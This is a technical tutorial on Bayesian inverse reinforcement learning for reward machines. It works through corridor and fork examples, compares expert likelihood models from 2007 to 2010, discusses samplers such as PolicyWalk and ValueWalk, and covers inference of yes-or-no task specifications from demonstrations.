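# Bayesian inference of reward machines from expert demonstrations

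## What a reward machine is and what it means to infer one from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of recovering an agent's objective from its behaviour. A learner watches an expert act, knows how the expert's surroundings respond to actions, and looks for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each step) under which those actions make sense. Most methods assume that the reward for a step depends only on where the agent is and what it does, but in many ordinary tasks it also depends on what happened earlier. For example, someone who has to bring a coffee to an office earns a reward for entering the office only if they have already fetched the coffee.

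A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that keeps track of the earlier events that matter and gives reward based on them. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines as a way for programmers to specify tasks for a learning agent. Bayesian inference of reward machines instead starts from recordings of an expert and computes how probable each candidate machine is as the expert's objective. The central question is how far these recordings narrow down the candidates, which depends on whether the expert makes mistakes and whether the recordings include the relevant events.

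### The environment, its labels and the machine

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the next state and reward don't depend on earlier states or actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner has all of these components except r.

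An expert moves among three cells in a row: a coffee room on the left, a hall in the middle and an office on the right. The expert starts in the hall and can step left or right; a step into a wall leaves the expert in place. A labelling function L maps each state to an event label, a symbol for whatever is relevant to the task there. Here L maps the coffee room to "coffee", the office to "office" and the hall to "none". Some definitions label whole transitions instead and allow several things to be true at once, so that a label is a set such as {coffee, mail}. What follows also applies to those definitions, since each set can be treated as a single symbol.

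A reward machine over these labels consists of

- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀,
- a transition function δ(u, ℓ), the next machine state after label ℓ arrives in machine state u,
- a reward function ρ(u, ℓ), the number that the machine pays out at that transition.

Details vary between papers. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), for instance, adds an accepting state to mark success and a rejecting state to mark failure.

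The machine for "coffee, then office" needs three states. The expert has no coffee in u₀, is carrying coffee in u₁, and has finished the delivery in u₂. Each entry below gives the next machine state and the reward.

| Machine state | "coffee" | "office" | "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁ (carrying coffee) | u₁, 0 | u₂, 1 | u₁, 0 |
| u₂ (delivered) | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 | u₂, 0 |

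An expert who walks from the hall to the coffee room, back through the hall and on to the office produces the label sequence coffee, none, office. The machine passes through u₀, u₁, u₁, u₂ and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 1. An expert who goes to the office, returns to the hall and enters the office again produces office, none, office. The machine stays in u₀ and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0. Both walks end with the same step from hall to office, but the reward for that step is 1 in the first walk and 0 in the second.

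In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) use a larger version of this task, set in a building with decorations that the agent must not step on. If the agent breaks one, the machine moves to a terminal state without reward. They also note that a machine with one state has no memory and is equivalent to an ordinary Markov reward. Adding states adds memory, but the memory is always finite, so no reward machine can express a reward that depends on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a place.

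### Why a reward on locations falls short

Without a reward machine, rewards placed on the cells of the corridor cannot single out the coffee run as the optimal behaviour. For any choice of rewards, the long-run values of stepping left and stepping right from the hall stay the same when the expert picks up coffee. An optimal expert therefore never sets off for the office if left is strictly better, and never fetches the coffee if right is strictly better. A tie, which all-zero rewards produce, permits the coffee run but equally permits pacing between the hall and the office all day.

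The same failure occurs when the expert acts with some randomness. If the expert steps left from the hall with probability p on every visit, the probability of one left step and one later right step is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. Choosing between left and right with equal probability already gives 1/4, so a reward on locations can explain the expert's choices in the hall no better than random choice can. The problem also occurs outside corridors. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves, for each of three ways of stating a task, that there are pairs of environment and task for which no Markov reward function realises the task.

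Inverse reinforcement learning without memory almost always failed when Memarian, Xu and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated an aerial vehicle that had to visit types of region in a prescribed order, and tested the learned rewards in ten new environments. Without memory, the mean success ratios on the three tasks were 0.002, 0.02 and 0.003. A variant with one memory bit per region type, set once the vehicle had been there, reached 0.93 and 0.89 on the first two tasks but only 0.11 on the third, which required a return to the first region at the end. Memarian and colleagues attribute the low score to this repetition, which the fixed bits could not represent. Their own method, which infers an automaton for the task and uses its state as memory, scored 0.95 on the first task and 0.96 on the third. Later work has assumed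 that memory is needed and concentrated on finding the right memory. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, infer the labelling function as well as the machine.

### The product process

Attaching the machine to the environment restores the Markov property. The product process is a decision process whose states are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. Its transitions and rewards are

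T′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = T(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δ(u, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise,

r′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = ρ(u, L(s′)).

The right-hand side depends on the past only through the current pair, because u records everything about the history that affects reward. The environment moves to s′, the labelling function maps s′ to a label, and u and that label determine both the reward and the next machine state. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy has the same expected discounted return in the product process as in the environment with the machine attached, so ordinary planning algorithms apply unchanged.

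In the corridor, the hall splits into several product states, and the best action differs between them. With γ = 0.9, stepping left from (hall, u₀) is worth 0.81 to an optimal expert, and stepping right is worth about 0.66. From (hall, u₁), left is still worth 0.81, but right is worth 1. The drawback is that the product has more states, |S| × |U| in total. Here that is nine, of which the expert can reach seven.

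Papers differ on whether the label of the first environment state moves the machine, and this choice shifts every machine state by one step. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) counts that label. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) starts the product in the machine's initial state and counts labels from the second environment state onwards. The choice makes no difference for an expert who starts in the hall, but an expert who starts in the coffee room begins with coffee under the 2025 definition and without it under the 2024 one.

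### What the learner sees

A demonstration in classical inverse reinforcement learning is a list of states and actions. For the coffee run, that list contains (hall, left) and (hall, right), so the expert seems to act inconsistently. The list omits the machine state at each step, which the learner cannot observe because it belongs to the machine the learner is trying to infer. But the learner can record the sequence of labels so far, so Topper and colleagues write each demonstrated step as a triple (s, λ, a), where λ is the label history up to action a. The two steps in the hall become (hall, empty history, left) and (hall, "coffee, none", right).

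Every candidate machine converts these histories into machine states of its own, by starting in its initial state and applying its transition function to one label after another:

δ*(u₀, ℓ₁ℓ₂…ℓₖ) = δ(…δ(δ(u₀, ℓ₁), ℓ₂)…, ℓₖ).

Under "coffee, then office", the history "coffee, none" leads to u₁. Under the rival machine "office, then coffee", the same history leaves the machine in its initial state, where it stays until an office visit. The triple (hall, "coffee, none", right) therefore corresponds to different states in the two product processes, and each candidate has to account for the expert's action from its own state. Many histories can lead to the same machine state. In a patrol task from the 2025 paper by Shehab and colleagues, with rooms to visit in the order A, B, C, D, the history A, A, A, B, C puts the machine in the same state as A, B, C.

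In much of the literature on learning reward machines, the learner gets more than behaviour alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent explores and records the reward at every step, so each trace pairs a label sequence with a reward sequence. A single recorded reward rules out any machine whose expected reward at that step differs from it by more than a known noise bound. Memarian and colleagues use a teacher instead. Their algorithm proposes a sequence of subgoals, the demonstrator tries it, and the environment's feedback shows whether it completes the task. Once the algorithm has built an automaton from these answers, it checks whether the automaton supports a reward function good enough to complete the task, and if not, it looks for a counterexample. It found a correct automaton within three rounds on all three of their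 tasks. Topper and colleagues point out that this teacher implicitly reveals reward information. A learner that sees only behaviour is not told when reward arrived or whether another order of events would have failed. If the expert can err, demonstrations can make a candidate machine less probable but cannot rule it out.

### The posterior over machines

Write M for a candidate machine and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule gives

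P(M | D) ∝ P(D | M) · P(M).

The prior P(M) is the probability assigned to machine M before seeing any demonstrations, and is usually higher for simpler machines. The likelihood P(D | M) is the probability that an expert with objective M would have taken the recorded actions. Computing it requires a model of how experts choose actions. The posterior is the product of the prior and the likelihood, normalised over all candidate machines.

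A crude expert model illustrates the rule. The expert takes the better action with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. Three machines have equal prior probability: "coffee, then office", "office, then coffee", and a one-state machine that gives a reward of 1 on every arrival in the office. The coffee run has three steps: left from the hall, right from the coffee room, and right from the hall. Under "coffee, then office", all three are the better action, so the likelihood is 0.9³ = 0.729. Under each of the other two machines, going right is better from the start, so the first step is a mistake and the likelihood is 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081. The posterior is about 82%, 9% and 9% after one demonstration, and about 98%, 1% and 1% after a second identical one.

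Repeating the walk doesn't change the relative odds of the two machines, because both assign the same probability to every step. In *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Murjani and Patel (2026) prove a general version of this result for automata that govern an environment's dynamics. They show that if two candidates give equal likelihood to every history that the observed policy can generate, their posterior odds equal their prior odds at every sample size. The proof cancels equal factors and applies directly to rewards. A mistake by the expert can distinguish the machines. If the expert wanders into the office first, returns to the hall and then heads left for the coffee, that step left has probability 0.9 under "office, then coffee" and 0.1 under the one-state machine.

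Real searches involve far more than three candidates. With three machine states, three labels and two possible rewards, each of the nine table entries can be filled in six ways, giving 6⁹ or about ten million tables (some of which describe the same machine with u₁ and u₂ renamed). In the classical problem, the unknown is a vector of rewards, one number per state, and the average of two vectors is again a vector, so a learner can report the posterior mean. Topper and colleagues find it unclear what averaging machines would mean. No table entry lies halfway between "go to u₁" and "go to u₂". One could run all the candidates side by side and average their rewards, but the combined machine may need a state for every combination of the candidates' states. Topper and colleagues instead look for the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the single machine with the highest posterior probability.

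That machine can represent the full posterior poorly. If we add a fourth label, "mail", which no cell of the corridor carries, the table gains a column with three entries and therefore 6³ = 216 possible fillings. The choice of filling doesn't affect the likelihood of any demonstration in this building. If the prior gives every filling equal probability, the most probable machine holds at most 1/216 of the posterior, and the search picks its mail column arbitrarily. As Murjani and Patel note, a point estimator returns one model with no indication that others fit equally well. An agent that takes this machine into a building with a mail room may seek out mail or ignore it, even though the demonstrations gave no evidence for either behaviour.

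## 2007–2010: Turning observed behaviour into a likelihood

The expert in the corridor example took the better action nine times in ten, regardless of how much better it was. A usable likelihood has to model an expert who makes mistakes that lose little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Three papers published between 2007 and 2010 provided such models, and most later work on inferring tasks from behaviour uses one of them. All three deal with rewards that depend only on the current state and action, so for a reward machine they apply in the product process.

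### Why optimality alone doesn't identify a reward

Suppose the learner assumes that the expert is optimal and looks for rewards that make every recorded action optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always works, because it makes any behaviour optimal, as it did in the corridor. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* that this reward doesn't predict the behaviour either, since an expert with zero reward might act at random or repeat one action forever.

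The zero reward is only the most extreme example of a reward that fits the expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. More data of the same kind doesn't reduce this set to a single reward, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is optimal. But in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) warn that other rewards make the expert's actions optimal in every state the demonstrations cover and different actions optimal elsewhere.

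If the expert model includes some randomness, demonstrations can provide evidence against the zero reward. Under the zero reward, all actions are worth the same, so the modelled expert chooses uniformly and each recorded action has probability 1/|A|. A reward that makes the recorded actions worth more than the alternatives gives them a higher probability, so its likelihood relative to the zero reward increases with every demonstration.

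### Action probabilities from long-run values

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based the probability of an action on its optimal Q-value. Q*(s, a; R) is the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, when the reward function is R. Written out in full, the model is

P(a | s, R) = exp(α Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ_b exp(α Q*(s, b; R)),

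where b runs over all actions available in s. The number α is the rationality coefficient. At α = 0 the expert chooses at random, and as α goes to infinity the expert always takes the best action. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their values: they are exp(α(Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, b))). Doubling all rewards has the same effect as doubling α, so a value of α means something only once the scale of the rewards is fixed.

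Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward rather than, for example, explore. They also assume that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change with time or earlier observations. Stationarity lets them multiply the probabilities of the individual steps. An expert on a coffee run has a stationary policy only in the product process, where Topper and colleagues use the same formula with separate Q-values for each candidate machine.

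The full probability of a demonstration also includes the environment's responses:

P(D | R) = ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R) × ∏ T(sᵢ₊₁ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

The second product is the same for every reward function, so it cancels when the posterior is normalised. If a gust of wind blows the expert off course, the expert's next action is evidence about the objective, but the gust is not. The learner still needs the transition function, but only to compute the Q-values.

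The sum over actions in the denominator changes with R, so it doesn't cancel when two rewards are compared. Ramachandran and Amir write it as a normalising constant and leave it out of that comparison. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues keep it in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), as do Topper and colleagues. Without it, the likelihood would depend on how good the chosen action was but not on how good the alternatives were.

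### The two-route example

An expert stands at a fork, the only place with a choice of route. The direct route reaches the office on step 2, and the other route passes a coffee corner and reaches the office on step 4. Arriving at the office ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. The two candidate machines, A ("reach the office") and B ("coffee, then office"), each give a reward of 1. The learner knows which cell is the coffee corner and, before seeing any behaviour, considers A four times as probable as B.

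A reward on step k is worth 0.9ᵏ⁻¹ at the fork. The values and the resulting action probabilities for α = 5 are as follows.

| | Value of direct route | Value of coffee route | P(coffee route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.9 | 0.729 | 1/(1 + e^0.855) ≈ 0.298 |
| Machine B | 0 | 0.729 | 1/(1 + e^−3.645) ≈ 0.975 |

Each demonstration of the coffee route multiplies the odds of B against A by 0.975/0.298, or about 3.27. The odds start at 1 to 4, so the posterior probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.45 after one demonstration, 0.73 after two and 0.90 after three. The evidence is moderate because an expert with machine A loses only 0.171 by taking the detour, and at this α makes that mistake in about three runs out of ten.

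The coffee route is worth 0.729 under both machines. They differ in the value of the route the expert didn't take, which enters the likelihood only through the denominator. If the learner dropped the denominator, both machines would receive the same likelihood, exp(5 × 0.729), and the probability of B would stay at 0.20 no matter how often the expert fetched coffee.

A third candidate, whose reward is always zero, gives each choice probability 1/2. After three demonstrations its likelihood is 0.125, compared with 0.926 for B and 0.027 for A. The zero reward therefore fits the demonstrations worse than B, the right explanation, but better than A, which makes the expert's choices look like repeated mistakes.

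### Sampling rewards, and why averaging them works

With two candidates the posterior takes a line of arithmetic. In the classical problem, summing over all reward vectors is infeasible. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that takes a random walk through the candidates and visits each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works on a grid of reward vectors:

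1. Start at a random grid point R and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random.
3. Move there with probability min(1, P(R′ | D)/P(R | D)); otherwise stay at R.
4. Repeat, and treat the visited points as samples from the posterior.

The rule uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so computing the normaliser P(D) is unnecessary. After the three demonstrations, the odds favour machine B over machine A by about 8.7 to 1. A walk that proposes switching between them therefore always accepts a move from A to B and accepts a move back with probability 1/8.7. In the long run it spends 90% of its time at B, which is B's posterior probability.

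The slowest step is computing the optimal Q-function, which a new reward vector can change at every state and action. PolicyWalk saves work by keeping the current optimal policy. For a fixed policy, Q-values are a linear function of the rewards, so they are quick to update. The algorithm replans only if some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy prescribes, and it starts from the old policy, which usually needs only a few corrections.

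Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, with a uniform prior, the walk comes close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this is no real restriction because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards, but at a fixed α, smaller rewards also mean a more random expert. The guarantee therefore covers only posteriors whose highest and lowest densities differ by at most a constant factor, and many informative demonstrations should produce a much sharper posterior.

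Ramachandran and Amir (2007) compared their method with Ng and Russell's algorithm on random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states. One simulated expert was a reinforcement learner that stopped short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither chose actions by the exponential formula that the method assumes, but the Bayesian estimates were still closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's and led to better policies. This is some evidence that the method can work when experts err in other ways, though both experts were simulated.

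From the samples, Ramachandran and Amir report the mean. If the agent follows a fixed policy π, the vector of its long-run values is

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹ R,

where T^π is the matrix of transition probabilities under π. This is linear in R, so the expected value of π over the posterior equals the value of π under the mean reward. The policy that is optimal for the mean reward therefore has the highest expected value of all policies. They prefer the mean to the most probable reward for another reason as well: these posteriors typically have several peaks, and a single peak represents them poorly.

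In the fork example, planning for the mean and planning for the most probable machine lead to different routes. Before any demonstration, A is the most probable machine, and an agent that plans for A takes the direct route. The average of the two machines gives a reward of 0.8 for reaching the office without coffee and 1 for reaching it with coffee. Under that reward, the direct route is worth 0.72 and the coffee route 0.729, so an agent that plans for the average takes the coffee route. Averaging is easy here because both machines can use the same machine states and transitions and differ only in their rewards. The problem that Topper and colleagues raised about averaging remains for machines with different transitions.

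### Maximum entropy over whole paths

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assigned probabilities to complete paths instead of single actions. They describe a path ζ by a vector of feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assume that its reward is θ·f_ζ for unknown weights θ. If a model of the expert produces the same average feature counts as the demonstrations, it earns the same average reward as the expert whatever θ is, because the reward is linear in the counts. Many distributions over paths meet this condition, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), which commits to nothing beyond the matched averages. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

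P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the numerators over all paths. Finding the weights that match the features turns out to be the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the average feature count in the demonstrations minus the average under the model, so the fit raises the weight of any feature that the expert shows more often than predicted. The method returns a single θ. A Bayesian learner can instead use the path distribution as its likelihood, with α times the path's return under machine M in place of θ·f_ζ, and combine it with a prior.

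At the two-route fork this gives the same numbers as before, since each route is one path, but the models differ when routes branch again. Ziebart and colleagues consider three equally rewarding paths between two points, two of which share their first step. Their model gives each path probability 1/3. The exp(αQ) model splits the probability evenly at the first step, then splits the shared half evenly between its two paths, giving 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. They regard this as a defect, because the model divides probability separately at each branching point, and the policy with the highest reward may not be the most probable.

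The same effect changes what a learner concludes about a machine. If the coffee route splits at the coffee corner into two equally long corridors, the exp(αQ) model still gives the expert with machine A a probability of 0.298 of heading for the coffee, because the best continuation is worth the same as before. Under maximum entropy, the probability rises to 0.46 because there are now two coffee paths and one direct path. Three coffee runs then raise the posterior probability of machine B to only 0.71 instead of 0.90, because the second corridor makes fetching coffee less surprising for an expert who only wants to reach the office.

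Which of these is right depends on how people choose. To test this, Ziebart and colleagues collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, modelled the roads as a process with more than 300,000 states, and tested on 7,403 trips. Maximum entropy gave the drivers' paths an average log probability of −6.85, against −7.91 for the exp(αQ) model, so a typical path was almost three times as probable. Its advantage in predicting routes was smaller. Its most likely path overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3%. A path model may suit drivers especially well because they choose among familiar routes. Each road segment also always leads to the same place, so the test couldn't show what happens when outcomes are uncertain.

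### Chance events and maximum causal entropy

For environments with chance events, Ziebart and colleagues multiply each path's exponential weight by the probability of its transitions. They present this as an approximation that assumes randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. When randomness matters more, the model predicts that the expert will take excessive risks.

Suppose the expert can take the stairs, which always give a reward of 0.5, or a lift, which gives a reward of 1 when it works and 0 when it is stuck. The lift works one time in five, so its average reward is 0.2 and the stairs are the better choice. With α = 5, the stairs have weight e^2.5 ≈ 12.2. The lift has two possible paths, with weights 0.2 × e⁵ ≈ 29.7 when it works and 0.8 × e⁰ = 0.8 when it is stuck. These add up to 30.5, so the modelled expert takes the lift with probability 30.5 / (30.5 + 12.2) ≈ 0.71.

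The exponential reward multiplies the probabilities of both the choice and the lucky outcome. Under this distribution, the lift works with probability 29.7/30.5, or 97%, although its real rate is 20%. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the result as risk-seeking behaviour that assumes an unrealistic degree of control over the environment, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference in such a model. A learner using this model assigns a low probability to sensible expert behaviour. Three trips by the stairs have a probability of only 0.02 under the correct reward, so the posterior shifts towards objectives that give no reward for the lift.

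Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, traced the problem to information. An expert at the lift door doesn't yet know whether the lift will work, so the outcome must not influence the choice. They replaced the entropy of actions given the whole sequence of states with the causal entropy, in which each action depends only on what has happened so far:

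H(A ‖ S) = Σₜ H(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

Maximising this quantity while matching the features leads to a recursion known as the soft Bellman equations. With α multiplied into the reward r and a discount factor γ, as in Gleave and Toyer's version, they are

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The learner starts at the final step and works backwards. Replacing the log-sum-exp in the second line with a maximum gives the standard equations for an optimal policy. The 2008 model uses a similar recursion but replaces the average of V(s′) with log Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) exp V(s′), which a single very good outcome can dominate. The two expressions are equal when every action has only one possible outcome.

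Gleave and Toyer attribute the bias to the entropy of a whole trajectory, which includes the randomness of the environment's responses. A model that maximises this entropy therefore favours actions with uncertain results, even bad ones. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the expert's own choices.

The soft recursion looks similar to the exp(αQ) model but differs in what it assumes about the expert's later choices. Q* assumes that the expert will act optimally from the next step on, while the soft Q-value assumes that the expert will keep choosing at random in the same way. The log-sum-exp also adds value to states with several good options. The two small examples distinguish all three models.

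| Expert model | P(lift) | Posterior of machine B after three coffee runs, with two corridors from the coffee corner |
|---|---|---|
| exp(αQ) | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.18 | 0.75 |

In the last column, causal entropy falls slightly above maximum entropy because its recursion discounts the bonus for having two corridors.

Ziebart and colleagues prove in the 2010 paper that, among models that predict each action from past information only, the maximum causal entropy model has the lowest worst-case prediction loss consistent with the matched features. They also tested it on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five flawed 100-step demonstrations of hovering. A controller optimised for the learned costs hovered better than the demonstrations, while one based on an earlier method that looks for a single optimal explanation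 did poorly. The experiment is small, so the theoretical argument is the stronger support for the method. For inferring reward machines in environments with chance events, plain maximum entropy is hard to justify, and the choice between the other two depends on whether the expert anticipates their own later mistakes.

### Bayesian samplers since PolicyWalk

Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that causal entropy methods had scaled to high-dimensional control problems, while Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning had worked only in simple environments such as small, discrete processes. The bottleneck was that every step of the random walk required solving a planning problem. Researchers first tried to avoid this by concentrating on states near the demonstrations. In 2021, they tried variational inference, which fits a distribution of a chosen simple shape to the posterior instead of sampling from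 it.

Bajgar and colleagues reversed the calculation in 2024. Computing Q-values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from Q-values takes one application of the Bellman equation, which gives the reward as the Q-value of an action minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Their sampler, ValueWalk, therefore proposes Q-values and computes the rewards from them to evaluate the prior. This calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use the gradient of the posterior to make long moves that it still usually accepts. They report that ValueWalk scales better than PolicyWalk in discrete environments and captures the posterior better than the 2021 variational method in continuous ones.

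Later work supports the concern about the variational shortcut. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk to decide which demonstrations to request next, and found the 2021 method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for this. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the older method tying its rewards to a single estimate of the Q-function, which makes its posterior far too narrow. The newer method puts a distribution over the Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it.

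These improvements apply only partly to reward machines. For a fixed transition table δ, the rewards ρ are a list of numbers, and a sampler can use gradients to explore them if it restricts the Q-values to those that some ρ could produce. A search over transition tables can't use gradients because the tables are discrete. It has to jump from one table to another and recompute the expert's action probabilities after each jump, as PolicyWalk did in 2007.

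## 2017–2018: A posterior over yes-or-no tasks with memory

A sampler that has to plan again after every jump can visit only a few machines. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) considers tasks that an expert either completes or doesn't, and replaces the planning problem with two success rates, the demonstrator's and that of someone acting at random.

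They call such a task a specification, which is a set φ of successful trajectories, all of the same fixed length. A trajectory earns a reward of 1 if it is in φ and 0 otherwise. "Coffee, then office, within three steps" is a specification, and it depends on history just as a reward machine does. Because the trajectories have bounded length, a finite-state machine can always check whether a trajectory is in φ, so every specification corresponds to a reward machine that gives a reward at most once, at the end. Specifications can't express goals that have degrees of success, such as running as fast as possible.

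In return, specifications combine safely, because an agent that satisfies the intersection of two specifications satisfies both. A sum of two numerical rewards gives no such guarantee, because the result depends on their relative scales. Numerical rewards can also fail when the environment changes. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to fit a reward for a robot that had to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. An agent with this reward recharged safely in the original grid. After they removed one recharging tile, the agent crossed lava to reach another under the same reward. The specification "recharge and never touch lava" rules out that path in both grids.

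### The likelihood from two success rates

Let p be the demonstrator's competence, the probability that they satisfy φ, and let q be the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy φ. Write r(ξ) for the probability that random actions produce the trajectory ξ. The maximum entropy model from 2008 then takes the form

P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · exp(λφ(ξ)) / Z,

where φ(ξ) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ and Z are constants that make the probabilities sum to 1 and the success rate equal p. Under random actions, the successful trajectories have total probability q and the failures 1 − q. The two constants therefore have to satisfy

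q·e^λ / Z = p and (1 − q) / Z = 1 − p.

The first equation gives e^λ/Z = p/q and the second gives 1/Z = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so

P(ξ | φ) = r(ξ) · p/q if ξ satisfies φ, and r(ξ) · (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it doesn't.

The modelled demonstrator succeeds with probability p. Given success or failure, its trajectory is distributed like a random actor's trajectory with the same outcome.

In the corridor example from the first section, three random steps from the hall produce eight equally likely sequences of left and right, one of which is the coffee run (left, right, right). For a competence of 0.9, the candidates compare as follows.

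| Specification, within three steps | q | P(coffee run) |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | 1/8 | 0.9 |
| Reach the office | 5/8 | 0.18 |
| Office, then coffee | 1/8 | 0.014 |

If the three are equally probable beforehand, one coffee run gives them posterior probabilities of about 82%, 16% and 1%. The calculation doesn't require Q-values or an optimal policy.

The constant λ acts as the rationality coefficient. *Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022) derives λ = logit(p) − logit(q), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). In the corridor, λ is about 4.1 for "coffee, then office" and 1.7 for "reach the office". Ramachandran and Amir's model uses one coefficient for all candidates, whereas here the competence p is the same for all three and λ is larger for tasks that random actions rarely complete.

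### From the likelihood to the posterior

Suppose that k of N demonstrations satisfy φ. Multiplying their probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

ln P(D | φ) = C + k ln(p/q) + (N − k) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where C is the same for every specification. The learner rarely knows the competence, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues estimate it separately for each candidate as p = k/N. With a uniform prior, the posterior becomes

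P(φ | D) ∝ exp(N · D(p ‖ q)), with D(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with success probabilities p and q. It is zero when the demonstrator succeeds as often as a random actor, and grows as the two rates move apart. Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets it through Sanov's theorem, which implies that the chance of N random attempts reaching a success rate as unusual as p is roughly exp(−N · D(p ‖ q)). The most probable task is therefore the one on which random attempts would be least likely to match the demonstrator's success rate.

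The formula gives a task φ and its negation the same likelihood, because replacing φ by its negation turns p into 1 − p and q into 1 − q, which leaves D unchanged. If an expert delivers the coffee nine times in ten, the demonstrations are as likely under the task of avoiding delivery as under the task of delivering it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator is at least as good as random, and assign probability zero to any specification with p < q. If p > q for a task, then 1 − p < 1 − q for its negation, so the negation is ruled out.

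### Ten demonstrations and two tasks

When every demonstration satisfies φ, p is 1 and the posterior weight reduces to (1/q)^N, the reciprocal of the probability that a random actor would satisfy φ in all N attempts. A tighter specification has a smaller q and so a larger weight, because it concentrates the demonstrator's probability on fewer trajectories. In environments without chance events, this is the size principle from research on concept learning: of two sets that both contain all the examples, the smaller is more probable.

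For example, one specification might have a random success rate of 0.2 and a tighter one a rate of 0.1. If ten demonstrations all satisfy both, each doubles the odds in favor of the tighter specification, giving 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. If eight satisfy both and two satisfy neither, the estimated competence is 0.8 under both specifications, so it cancels out of the odds. The eight successes multiply the odds by 2⁸ = 256. Each failure multiplies them by 0.8/0.9, because the tighter specification leaves more ways to fail, which makes any particular failure slightly less probable. The final odds are about 202 to 1.

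The demonstrator's mistakes matter much more when they break only the stricter of two tasks. For example, every trajectory that satisfies "coffee, then office" also satisfies "reach the office", so a demonstrator who sometimes skips the coffee but still reaches the office breaks only the first task.

| Demonstrations satisfying the looser task | Demonstrations satisfying the tighter task | Posterior odds |
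|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 to 1 for the tighter |
| 8 | 8 (the same ones) | 202 to 1 for the tighter |
| 10 | 9 | 4.4 to 1 for the tighter |
| 10 | 8 | 12 to 1 for the looser |

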